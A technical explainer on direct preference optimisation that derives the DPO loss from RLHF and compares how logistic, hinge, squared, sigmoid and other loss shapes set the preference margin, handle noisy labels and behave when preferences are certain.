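# Loss shapes in direct preference optimisation and what they do to the likelihood of preferred responses

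## Preference pairs, the reference model and the margin

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to generate responses that score higher. DPO skips both stages and applies a loss function (a formula whose value training reduces) directly to the probabilities that the language model assigns to the two responses.

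In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO performed at least as well as PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. With GPT-4 as judge, summaries from the DPO model beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in later comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO and related methods extensively because they are simple to run.

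DPO originally used the logistic loss. Researchers have since tried many others, and most of them act on the same quantity, the margin. It measures how much training has changed the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

### The log-probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

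$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the model and comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a "policy". A product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so in practice people work with its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Natural logarithms are measured in nats, and adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by $e$, about 2.72.

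A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of −100 nats, or a probability of roughly $4 \times 10^{-44}$. This does not mean the response is bad, because any particular long text is improbable, and a longer one is usually more so. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, because a probability cannot exceed one.

### Preference pairs and the reference model

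A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Human raters labelled the older datasets. Rafailov and colleagues used one from Anthropic with 170,000 conversations, each ending in two model-written responses and a record of which one a person preferred. According to Lambert, the popular datasets now mostly rely on a strong model to rate the outputs of other models. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the preferred responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

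A preference label records which of two responses was preferred, but not by how much. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) define the underlying quantity as $p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. A dataset usually contains one draw from that distribution for each pair, so a pair on which 95 of 100 raters would agree can look the same in the training data as a pair on which 55 would agree.

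Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, normally because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of this starting model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is there because rewards learned from comparisons are accurate only for text that resembles the compared responses. Without some restraint, a model in pursuit of reward can drift into text where the scores are wrong, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers and lose its variety. RLHF therefore sets a price on distance from the reference model and measures that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

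$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average gain in log-probability over the reference model, measured in nats, across responses drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Suppose only two responses exist and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A trained model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, about 0.37 nats.

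The full objective of RLHF is then to find the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward of a response and $\beta$ is a positive constant, the exchange rate between reward and divergence. A large $\beta$ makes each nat of drift expensive.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nobody observes the reward. What the data contain is comparisons, and some assumption has to link the two. RLHF and DPO both use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each response a single score and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

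$$z = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l), \qquad p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

This is a strong assumption about people. If every response has one score, preferences must follow a single order. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences can run in a circle when different qualities decide different comparisons. DPO keeps the single-score assumption unchanged.

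Ordinary RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to train the reward model. Developers fit $r$ by maximising the probability of the observed labels, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the pairs.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

The derivation of DPO begins by solving the RLHF objective with pen and paper, as if the reward were already available. Both terms of the objective are averages over the same responses, so for a single prompt they combine into one expression:

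$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

with

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The trained model $\pi$ appears only in the last term, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective reaches its maximum when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. This optimal model multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divides by the normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If the two responses from before each have a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal model gives the better response a probability of 0.73 when $\beta = 1$ and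 0.99995 when $\beta = 0.1$.

The formula is useless for direct computation, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so the reward of a response is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, plus a constant that depends on the prompt alone. The log-ratio is the response's log-probability under one model minus its log-probability under the reference model. Write $a_w$ for the log-ratio of the preferred response and $a_l$ for that of the rejected one.

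Now the intractable constant drops out. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both:

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \,(a_w - a_l)$$

The difference $a_w - a_l$ is the margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write it as $\rho$, and $u = \beta\rho$ is then the scaled margin. What remains is to put the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, insert the scaled margin into the Bradley–Terry formula, and make the observed labels as probable as possible, just as one would when fitting a reward model. For one pair, the loss is

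$$-\log \sigma(u) = \log\left(1 + e^{-u}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the logistic loss on the scaled margin, averaged over all pairs. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from each model. The two from the reference model never change, so one can compute them once and store them.

DPO's equivalence to RLHF depends on the assumptions made in the derivation. According to Azar and colleagues, the two methods have the same optimal solutions if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward is the one that the fitting procedure would find at its optimum. Because this result assumes perfect optimisation, it does not guarantee equivalence for a training run on a finite set of pairs that stops after an epoch or so.

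### One pair in numbers

Suppose that both responses in a pair have a log-probability of −100 nats under the reference model. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so at the outset both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. After some training the preferred response stands at −97 and the rejected one at −102. Then

$$a_w = -97 - (-100) = 3, \qquad a_l = -102 - (-100) = -2, \qquad \rho = 3 - (-2) = 5$$

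The preferred response is now about 20 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a seventh as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, the scaled margin is 0.5 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.5})$, about 0.474. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this margin implies that 62% of raters would prefer $y_w$. With $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same two log-ratios give a scaled margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, which implies that 92% would prefer it.

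The margin is relative to the reference model, so it can be positive even when the trained model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. If the rejected response in the example instead starts at −90 and ends at −92, while the preferred one still moves from −100 to −97, the log-ratios are still 3 and −2, and the margin and the loss are unchanged. But the trained model is about 148 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a region of such models, which improve on the reference model but still give the rejected response the higher probability.

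They also conclude, more strongly, that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the RLHF optimum itself ranks a pair wrongly. That seems doubtful, because no step of the derivation requires $\pi^*$ to give the preferred response the higher probability, and neither does the proof by Azar and colleagues that the optima coincide under Bradley–Terry. A strongly biased reference model can leave both methods with the wrong ranking. Whether or not the objectives differ, a positive margin does not mean that the preferred response is now more likely than the rejected one.

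Raheja and Pochhi note that the log-ratio is undefined when the reference model gives a response zero probability, and unreliable when that probability is tiny. This is one reason to draw the pairs from the reference model or a model close to it. When Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable starting model for a dataset, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

### What the margin leaves undecided

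In theory, the right margin for a pair is the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin should be about 5 if 62% of raters would choose $y_w$, and nearly 14 if 80% would. But a single label is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the margin, and the margin the model learns depends heavily on the shape of the loss function. Tang and colleagues show that many other functions $f(u)$ can replace the logistic loss.

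Because $Z(x)$ cancels, the loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios and not on their level. Log-ratios of 3 and −2 give a margin of 5. So do 5 and 0, where only the preferred response's likelihood has changed, and −3 and −8, where both responses have become less likely. The logistic loss is 0.474 in all three cases. Anyone who chooses a loss for preference pairs therefore has to decide how large the margin should become and which response's likelihood should change to produce it.

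## Reading a loss by its slope, its minimum and its tail

The shape of the loss function $f(u)$, plotted against the scaled margin $u$, determines how large the margin becomes. The slope at a given $u$ determines how hard a training step pushes a pair with that margin, and in which direction. The minimum, if there is one, is the margin at which the push stops. The tail, far to the right of the curve, determines what happens to pairs that already have a large positive margin.

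### Preference learning as classification

Tang and colleagues derive their family of losses by treating preference learning as binary classification. The input is a prompt with two responses in arbitrary order. The label is +1 if the rater preferred the first response and −1 if the rater preferred the second. The model's prediction is the sign of the difference in reward, which in DPO is the sign of the scaled margin. If we swap the responses whenever the label is −1, the preferred one always comes first, so a positive $u$ means a correct prediction.

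The obvious loss for this task is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Its curve is flat except for a jump at zero, so it has no slope for training to follow. Statisticians have therefore long used smoother curves instead. Tang and colleagues examined six of these and found that three already had counterparts among preference methods.

| Loss | $f(u)$ | Preference method | Slope at $u = 0$ | Curve for large positive $u$ |
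|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ | DPO | −0.5 | keeps falling towards 0 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1 - u)$ | SLiC | −1 | flat at 0 from $u = 1$ |
| Squared | $(u - 1)^2$ | IPO | −2 | rises from $u = 1$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | none | −1 | keeps falling towards 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0, 1 - u)^2$ | none | −2 | flat at 0 from $u = 1$ |
| Savage | $1/(1 + e^{u})^2$ | none | −0.25 | keeps falling towards 0 |

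SLiC is sequence likelihood calibration. Its original version also has a supervised term, which the table omits. IPO is identity preference optimisation, the method of Azar and colleagues.

Five of the six losses are convex, meaning that the slope never decreases as $u$ grows, although Tang and colleagues call the whole family convex. The exception is the Savage loss, which Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) list as non-convex in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. Its slope confirms this, since it is steepest at about $u = -0.7$ and flattens out on both sides. The Savage loss resists outliers because its slope is small for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. At $u = -4$, the slope is −0.035, compared with −54.6 for the exponential loss. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) widens the family to quasi-convex functions, which can have only one valley but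 need not be convex, and this wider family includes the Savage loss.

The classification view also gives guarantees on accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the margin's sign matches the rater's choice. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply standard results on the logistic loss to DPO. If the average loss is within $\Delta$ of its lowest possible value, accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ of the best possible. A model whose loss is 0.005 above the optimum is therefore at most 10 percentage points short of the best accuracy.

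DPO may be unable to reach the best possible value, though, because it computes every margin as a difference between two scores. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Each comparison implies a score difference of 1, so A's score must be 2 higher than C's, and 88% of raters should prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences give a consistent order. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model doesn't remove this error.

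### Why the curve must slope downwards at zero

Every pair starts training at $u = 0$. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \log \pi(y_w \mid x)} = \beta f'(u), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial \log \pi(y_l \mid x)} = -\beta f'(u)$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a negative slope pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, each with strength $\beta |f'(u)|$. A positive slope reverses both pushes. If $f'(0)$ were positive, the first training step would favour the rejected responses. If it were zero, as it is for $f(u) = u^2$, every pair would start at the minimum and the model would never change.

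The same condition gives the margin the right sign when raters disagree. Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response. Averaged over raters, the loss is $p f(u) + (1-p) f(-u)$, and its slope at zero is $(2p - 1) f'(0)$. When $p$ is above one half and $f'(0)$ is negative, this slope is also negative. If $f$ is convex, the lowest point must then lie to the right of zero, so the margin has the sign the majority would choose, even if the majority is only 51%. Statisticians call this Bayes consistency. It applies to each pair separately, so it assumes that the model can set each margin freely.

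Near zero, the smooth losses differ less than their formulas suggest. Tang and colleagues approximate $f$ there by its first two derivatives:

$$f(u) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,u + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,u^2$$

The first-order term rewards a positive margin, and the second-order term penalises any departure from zero, which holds the model near the reference. Together they form a parabola, so early in training every smooth convex loss with some curvature at zero behaves like a squared loss. For the logistic loss, $f'(0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $f''(0) = \tfrac{1}{4}$, so the parabola has its minimum at $u = 2$. The logistic loss still has a slope of −0.12 there, so the approximation has broken down by that point.

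### Slopes along the curve

| Slope $f'(u)$ | $u = -1$ | $u = 0$ | $u = 1$ | $u = 2$ | $u = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.018 |
| Hinge | −1 | −1 | −1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| Exponential | −2.72 | −1 | −0.37 | −0.14 | −0.018 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a scaled margin of 1 is a margin of 10 nats, which means the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 22,000 times what it was under the reference model. The last column corresponds to a margin of 40 nats.

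The logistic loss keeps pushing a correctly ranked pair in the same direction, but more weakly. At $u = 1$ the push is a little over half its initial strength, and at $u = 4$ it is under 4%. The size of the slope is $\sigma(-u)$, the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the opposite preference. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that this weight starts at ½ for every pair and decreases continuously as the margin grows, without reaching zero. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

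The hinge loss has a slope of −1 everywhere below $u = 1$ and 0 everywhere above it. A pair at $u = 0.5$, already on the correct side of zero, therefore gets the same push as a pair at $u = -1$, and a pair above $u = 1$ gets none.

With the squared loss, the upward push on the margin weakens steadily as $u$ rises, disappears at $u = 1$ and then reverses. At $u = 2$ the loss pushes the margin down as strongly as it pushes it up at $u = 0$, where training starts. At $u = 4$ the downward push is three times as strong, and stronger than the upward push on a wrongly ranked pair at $u = -1$. So the pairs that the model separates most widely can have the largest influence on training, and that influence narrows their margins.

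The exponential and logistic rows are almost the same by $u = 4$ because the two curves converge as $u$ increases, but they differ for negative $u$. At $u = -4$ the logistic slope is −0.98, close to its limit of −1, while the exponential slope is −54.6 and has no limit. Under the exponential loss, a single mislabelled pair that the model confidently ranks the other way can therefore outweigh dozens of ordinary pairs.

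Comparisons along a row are more informative than comparisons down a column. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies every slope in its row by ten, much like raising the learning rate, but doesn't change the ratios within the row or move the minimum. The slope at $u = -1$ is 2.7 times the slope at $u = 1$ under the logistic loss, and 7.4 times under the exponential loss.

The full push is the slope's magnitude times $\beta$, and these two factors can offset each other. For the earlier pair with log-ratios of 3 and −2, the slope is −0.378 and the push is 0.0378 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the slope is −0.076 and the push is 0.0379. Raising $\beta$ fivefold barely changes the push on this pair, though at the start of training it makes the push five times as strong.

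### Equal cost on both sides of a target

People call a preference loss "symmetric" for at least three reasons. Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that the word is ambiguous even in the classification literature.

One kind of symmetric loss is target-symmetric, meaning that it has its minimum at a target $t$ and $f(t + d) = f(t - d)$ for every distance $d$. Overshooting and undershooting the target by the same amount therefore give the same loss. The squared loss is target-symmetric around 1, so scaled margins of $u = 0$ and $u = 2$ both give a loss of 1. In the slope table, its slopes at equal distances from the target are equal in size and opposite in sign, such as −2 at $u = 0$ and +2 at $u = 2$. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses have a threshold at 1, but they lack this symmetry because they are zero for any scaled margin above it.

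IPO's squared loss pulls the margin back down once it passes the target, as the positive slopes in its row show. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) leaves this out when it describes the loss as "encouraging the margin to exceed a fixed target".

The logistic loss can't be target-symmetric, because its curve falls everywhere. Whatever target one picks, an overshoot is always cheaper than an equal shortfall.

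### A constant sum, as protection against wrong labels

The second meaning, noise symmetry, is that $f(u) + f(-u)$ equals a constant $K$ for every $u$. Differentiating gives $f'(u) = f'(-u)$, so the slope must have the same size and sign at $u$ and $-u$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1 + e^{u})$, with slopes of −0.20, −0.25 and −0.20 at −1, 0 and 1. Another is the ramp loss, which is 1 up to $u = -1$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $u = 1$ and stays there. Neither loss penalises an overshoot, so a noise-symmetric loss need not have a target margin.

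The logistic loss fails this test too. Taking $e^{u}$ out of the logarithm gives

$$f(-u) = \log(1 + e^{u}) = u + \log(1 + e^{-u}) = u + f(u)$$

and so $f(-u) - f(u) = u$. The two values differ except at zero, which rules out a mirror image around zero. Their sum is $2f(u) + u$, which is 1.39 at $u = 0$ and 2.25 at $u = 2$, so it isn't constant either.

A constant sum is useful when some labels are wrong. Suppose each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. A reversed label turns $u$ into $-u$, so the expected loss for a pair is

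$$(1 - \varepsilon) f(u) + \varepsilon f(-u) = (1 - 2\varepsilon) f(u) + \varepsilon K$$

With 20% wrong labels, the expected loss is $0.6 f(u) + 0.2K$. Shrinking the loss and adding a constant does not change which of two models has the lower expected loss, so the best model in expectation is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones. For the logistic loss, the expected loss is $f(u) + \varepsilon u$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels. The extra term grows with the margin, so the best model can differ between noisy and clean labels.

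How much this matters depends on how flexible the model is. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) points out that a completely flexible model gets the right classification from noisy labels with any Bayes-consistent loss. Random reversals shrink a majority, from 90% to 74% when $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but never turn it into a minority. For restricted models, the paper cites Long and Servedio (2010), who constructed data on which a linear model does no better than chance after any amount of random label noise, for every smooth convex loss that decreases towards zero, including the logistic and exponential losses. A large language model is far more flexible than a linear one, but it also trains on a limited number of pairs and can memorise wrong labels, which neither result covers.

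A constant sum is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. The squared loss does not have a constant sum, but van Rooyen and colleagues note that it is robust for linear models. Random reversals lower its target from 1 to $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which shrinks all of a linear model's margins by the same factor without changing their signs.

The property is almost incompatible with convexity. If $f$ is convex, then so is $f(-u)$. But $f(-u) = K - f(u)$ is also concave, so $f$ must be a straight line. Van Rooyen and colleagues call the loss $1 - u$ "unhinged" because it is the hinge loss without the floor at zero, so it falls without limit. The sigmoid and ramp losses avoid this by flattening out, so badly ranked pairs, which lie on the left, produce little or no gradient. That helps if the label is wrong, but the model also learns little from difficult pairs that are correctly labelled.

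*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced these losses to preference training under the name SymPO. They prove that minimising a noise-symmetric loss on noisy labels still gives a reward that ranks responses in the true order, and that a model trained this way has a higher expected true reward than the reference model. The proof assumes unlimited data that cover every possible pair.

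Nishimori and colleagues also argue that the result holds when errors are more common in one direction. Swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs averages the two error rates. In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs and raters always label those correctly, but they mislabel half of the rest, so the overall error rate is 10%. The averaging is valid only if errors don't depend on what the responses contain, which they list as a limitation. This condition excludes one of their motivating cases, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. Such an annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better, and a loss with a constant sum can't correct those errors.

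In a first experiment, they trained a small network to rank images of handwritten digits by value, on 10,000 pairs with a share of the labels reversed. The figures are the percentages of test pairs that the network ranked correctly.

| Loss | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
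| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses are clearly better under noise. The unhinged loss has the same constant-sum property and loses the least accuracy, but its accuracy is much lower to begin with, so the property alone isn't enough to make a loss good.

The gains were smaller for language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o-mini compared the outputs with reference answers. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% with no reversed labels to 55.5% with 40% reversed, while the sigmoid loss's fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. On Anthropic's dataset, DPO fell from 84.5% to 79.6% and the sigmoid loss from 85.8% to 82.1%. The sigmoid loss already led by 3.0 points on UltraFeedback with no labels reversed, which is more than half of its 5.2-point lead with 40% reversed.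 Errors in the original labels may explain that early lead, but the experiments also used $\beta = 0.1$ for every loss, which may suit some shapes better than others.

A noise-symmetric loss also discards the strength of a preference. When a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response, the average loss is $(2p - 1) f(u) + (1 - p) K$. For any $p$ above 1/2, this is lowest where $f$ is lowest. Under the sigmoid loss, a pair with 55% agreement and a pair with 95% agreement therefore both have their optimum at an infinite margin. Under the logistic loss, the optimum is the log-odds of the preference, which is 0.2 for the first pair and 2.9 for the second. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that no noise-symmetric loss lets one recover $p$ from the optimal margin.

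### Balance between the two responses

The third meaning of symmetry concerns the two responses. The derivatives of any margin loss with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite, as shown above. With respect to the probabilities themselves, they are not. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is $1/\pi$, so

$$\left| \frac{\partial f / \partial \pi(y_w \mid x)}{\partial f / \partial \pi(y_l \mid x)} \right| = \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}$$

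Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, call a loss balanced if these two derivatives cancel on average, and attribute several of DPO's weaknesses to imbalance. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, derive a similar ratio after dividing each probability by its value under the reference model. This ratio is $e^{-\rho}$, which is below one whenever the margin is positive. They conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones.

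The two versions can give opposite results. In the earlier example, where the preferred response ends at −97 nats and the rejected one at −102, both ratios are 1/148, and the loss is far more sensitive to the rejected response. But if the rejected response starts at −90 and ends at −92, the ratio that Ma and colleagues use is 148, while the ratio that Feng and colleagues use is still 1/148. By Ma and colleagues' ratio, DPO is therefore more sensitive to the rejected response only if the model already assigns that response a lower likelihood than the preferred one.

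Feng and colleagues' conclusion also doesn't follow from the ratio. It would follow if training adjusted the two probabilities directly, but training adjusts the model's weights. Suppose a step raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.01 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.01. Each probability then changes by about 1% of its value, so the larger probability changes more in absolute terms. With log-probabilities of −97 and −102, the preferred response gains 148 times as much probability as the rejected one loses. In Ma and colleagues' own simplified model, where each response has an independent score, DPO likewise changes the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions.

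In a real language model the responses share weights, so a push on one also moves the other, and the preferred response can lose probability even though the loss pushes it up. The choice of $f$ doesn't change how the loss divides its push between the two responses, because the slope $f'(u)$ cancels out of both ratios wherever it isn't zero. The ratios are therefore the same for the logistic, squared and sigmoid losses.

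## When the margin has no upper limit

The slope of the logistic loss never reaches zero, so when every label for a pair favours the same response, a larger margin always gives a lower loss and no finite margin is optimal. Azar and colleagues based their criticism of DPO on this fact. They argue that β no longer keeps the trained model close to the reference model on such pairs.

### Certain preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

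Suppose that every rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model then requires $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)) = 1$, and no finite difference in reward satisfies this, because the sigmoid only approaches 1. The difference has to be infinite. In the optimal model, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \, e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))/\beta}$$

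If the difference in the exponent is infinite, the ratio is zero however large β is, so the optimal model never generates the rejected response, even if the reference model generated it half the time.

The effect sets in gradually as agreement approaches 100%. To hold the optimal margin at 5 nats, β has to be 0.28 when 80% of raters agree, 0.92 when 99% agree and 1.84 when 99.99% agree. Azar and colleagues trace this to the log-odds, which change more per percentage point near certainty. Raising agreement from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the difference in reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

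Raters rarely all agree on a real comparison, but a small sample of them easily can. If 80% of all raters prefer $y_w$, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and five will all choose it 33% of the time. With a single rater, the observed share is always 0 or 1. For a fifth of pairs with this 80% preference, that rater picks the worse response, and the loss is then lowest at an infinite margin in favour of that response.

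Some tasks have preferences that really are certain. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) considers mathematics problems where one answer is correct and the other is wrong, so the true preference probability is 1 and more raters would not change it. For a finite set of prompts and responses that follow the Bradley–Terry model, *Explicit Preference Optimization* shows that the optimal rewards are finite if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The logistic loss therefore has an infinite optimum only where the preferences, or the labels used in their place, are certain.

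Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model that has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and a uniform reference. In the data, A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every value of β they tried. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with six losses at β = 1. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged on A, while the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses kept A's probability closer to the reference.

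Azar and colleagues expect answers that never win to be more common in real data than answers that always win. Lowering the probability of an answer that never wins always reduces the DPO loss, so training pushes that probability towards zero at any β. Most rejected responses in a preference dataset are answers of this kind, because they appear in only one pair and lose.

### The optimal margin for each loss

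Whether a loss has a finite optimum depends on its shape and on $p$, the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. For a smooth loss, the slope of the average over raters, $p f(u) + (1-p) f(-u)$, is zero at the optimum:

$$p f'(u) = (1-p) f'(-u)$$

For the logistic loss, $f'(u) = -\sigma(-u)$, so the condition is $p\,\sigma(-u) = (1-p)\,\sigma(u)$. Since $\sigma(u)/\sigma(-u) = e^u$, the optimal scaled margin is $\log(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds again. The exponential loss gives $p e^{-u} = (1-p)e^{u}$, so $e^{2u} = p/(1-p)$ and the optimum is half the log-odds. For the squared loss, the condition reduces to $p(u-1) + (1-p)(u+1) = 0$, which gives $u = 2p - 1$.

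The hinge loss has a corner, so it needs a separate argument. For $u$ between −1 and 1, the average loss is $1 - (2p-1)u$, which falls as $u$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half. Beyond $u = 1$, the loss from raters who prefer $y_w$ is zero, while the loss from the others keeps rising. The optimum is therefore exactly 1, whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

| Loss | Optimal $u$ for $p$ between ½ and 1 | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 1$ |
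|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(p/(1-p))$ | 1.39 | infinite |
| Savage | $\log(p/(1-p))$ | 1.39 | infinite |
| Exponential | $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(p/(1-p))$ | 0.69 | infinite |
| Squared | $2p - 1$ | 0.6 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | $2p - 1$ | 0.6 | 1 or more |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Ramp | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Sigmoid | infinite | infinite | infinite |

When raters disagree and the data record their disagreement, the logistic, exponential, squared and hinge losses have fairly similar optimal margins. At β = 0.1 and $p = 0.8$, these are 13.9, 6.9, 6 and 10 nats respectively. At $p = 1$, the optimal margin for the squared loss rises only to 10 nats, while the logistic and exponential losses have no finite optimum. This is why Azar and colleagues gave IPO a squared loss.

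When raters disagree, the logistic loss has a finite optimal margin, but the sigmoid loss has an infinite one for any majority, however small. The sigmoid loss's noise symmetry protects it against wrong labels but doesn't limit the margin.

### One label per pair

The $p = 1$ column describes ordinary preference data if the model can fit each label separately. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes each training step by comparing a response's win rate in the data with the win rate the model implies, which is the average of $\sigma(u)$ over the same comparisons. A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the response's probability if its win rate in the data is higher than the implied win rate, and lowers it if the implied win rate is higher.

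If five people rate a pair and four choose $y_w$, the loss stops pushing the margin wider when the model's predicted win rate, $\sigma(u)$, reaches 0.8, at a scaled margin $u$ of 1.39. If only one person rates the pair, the win rate in the data is 1. The predicted rate is 0.982 at $u = 4$ and 0.9997 at $u = 8$, but it never reaches 1, so the loss keeps pushing the margin wider. This result doesn't account for the effect that responses have on one another through shared weights. In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues found that many preferred responses lost probability when they trained on a whole batch of pairs.

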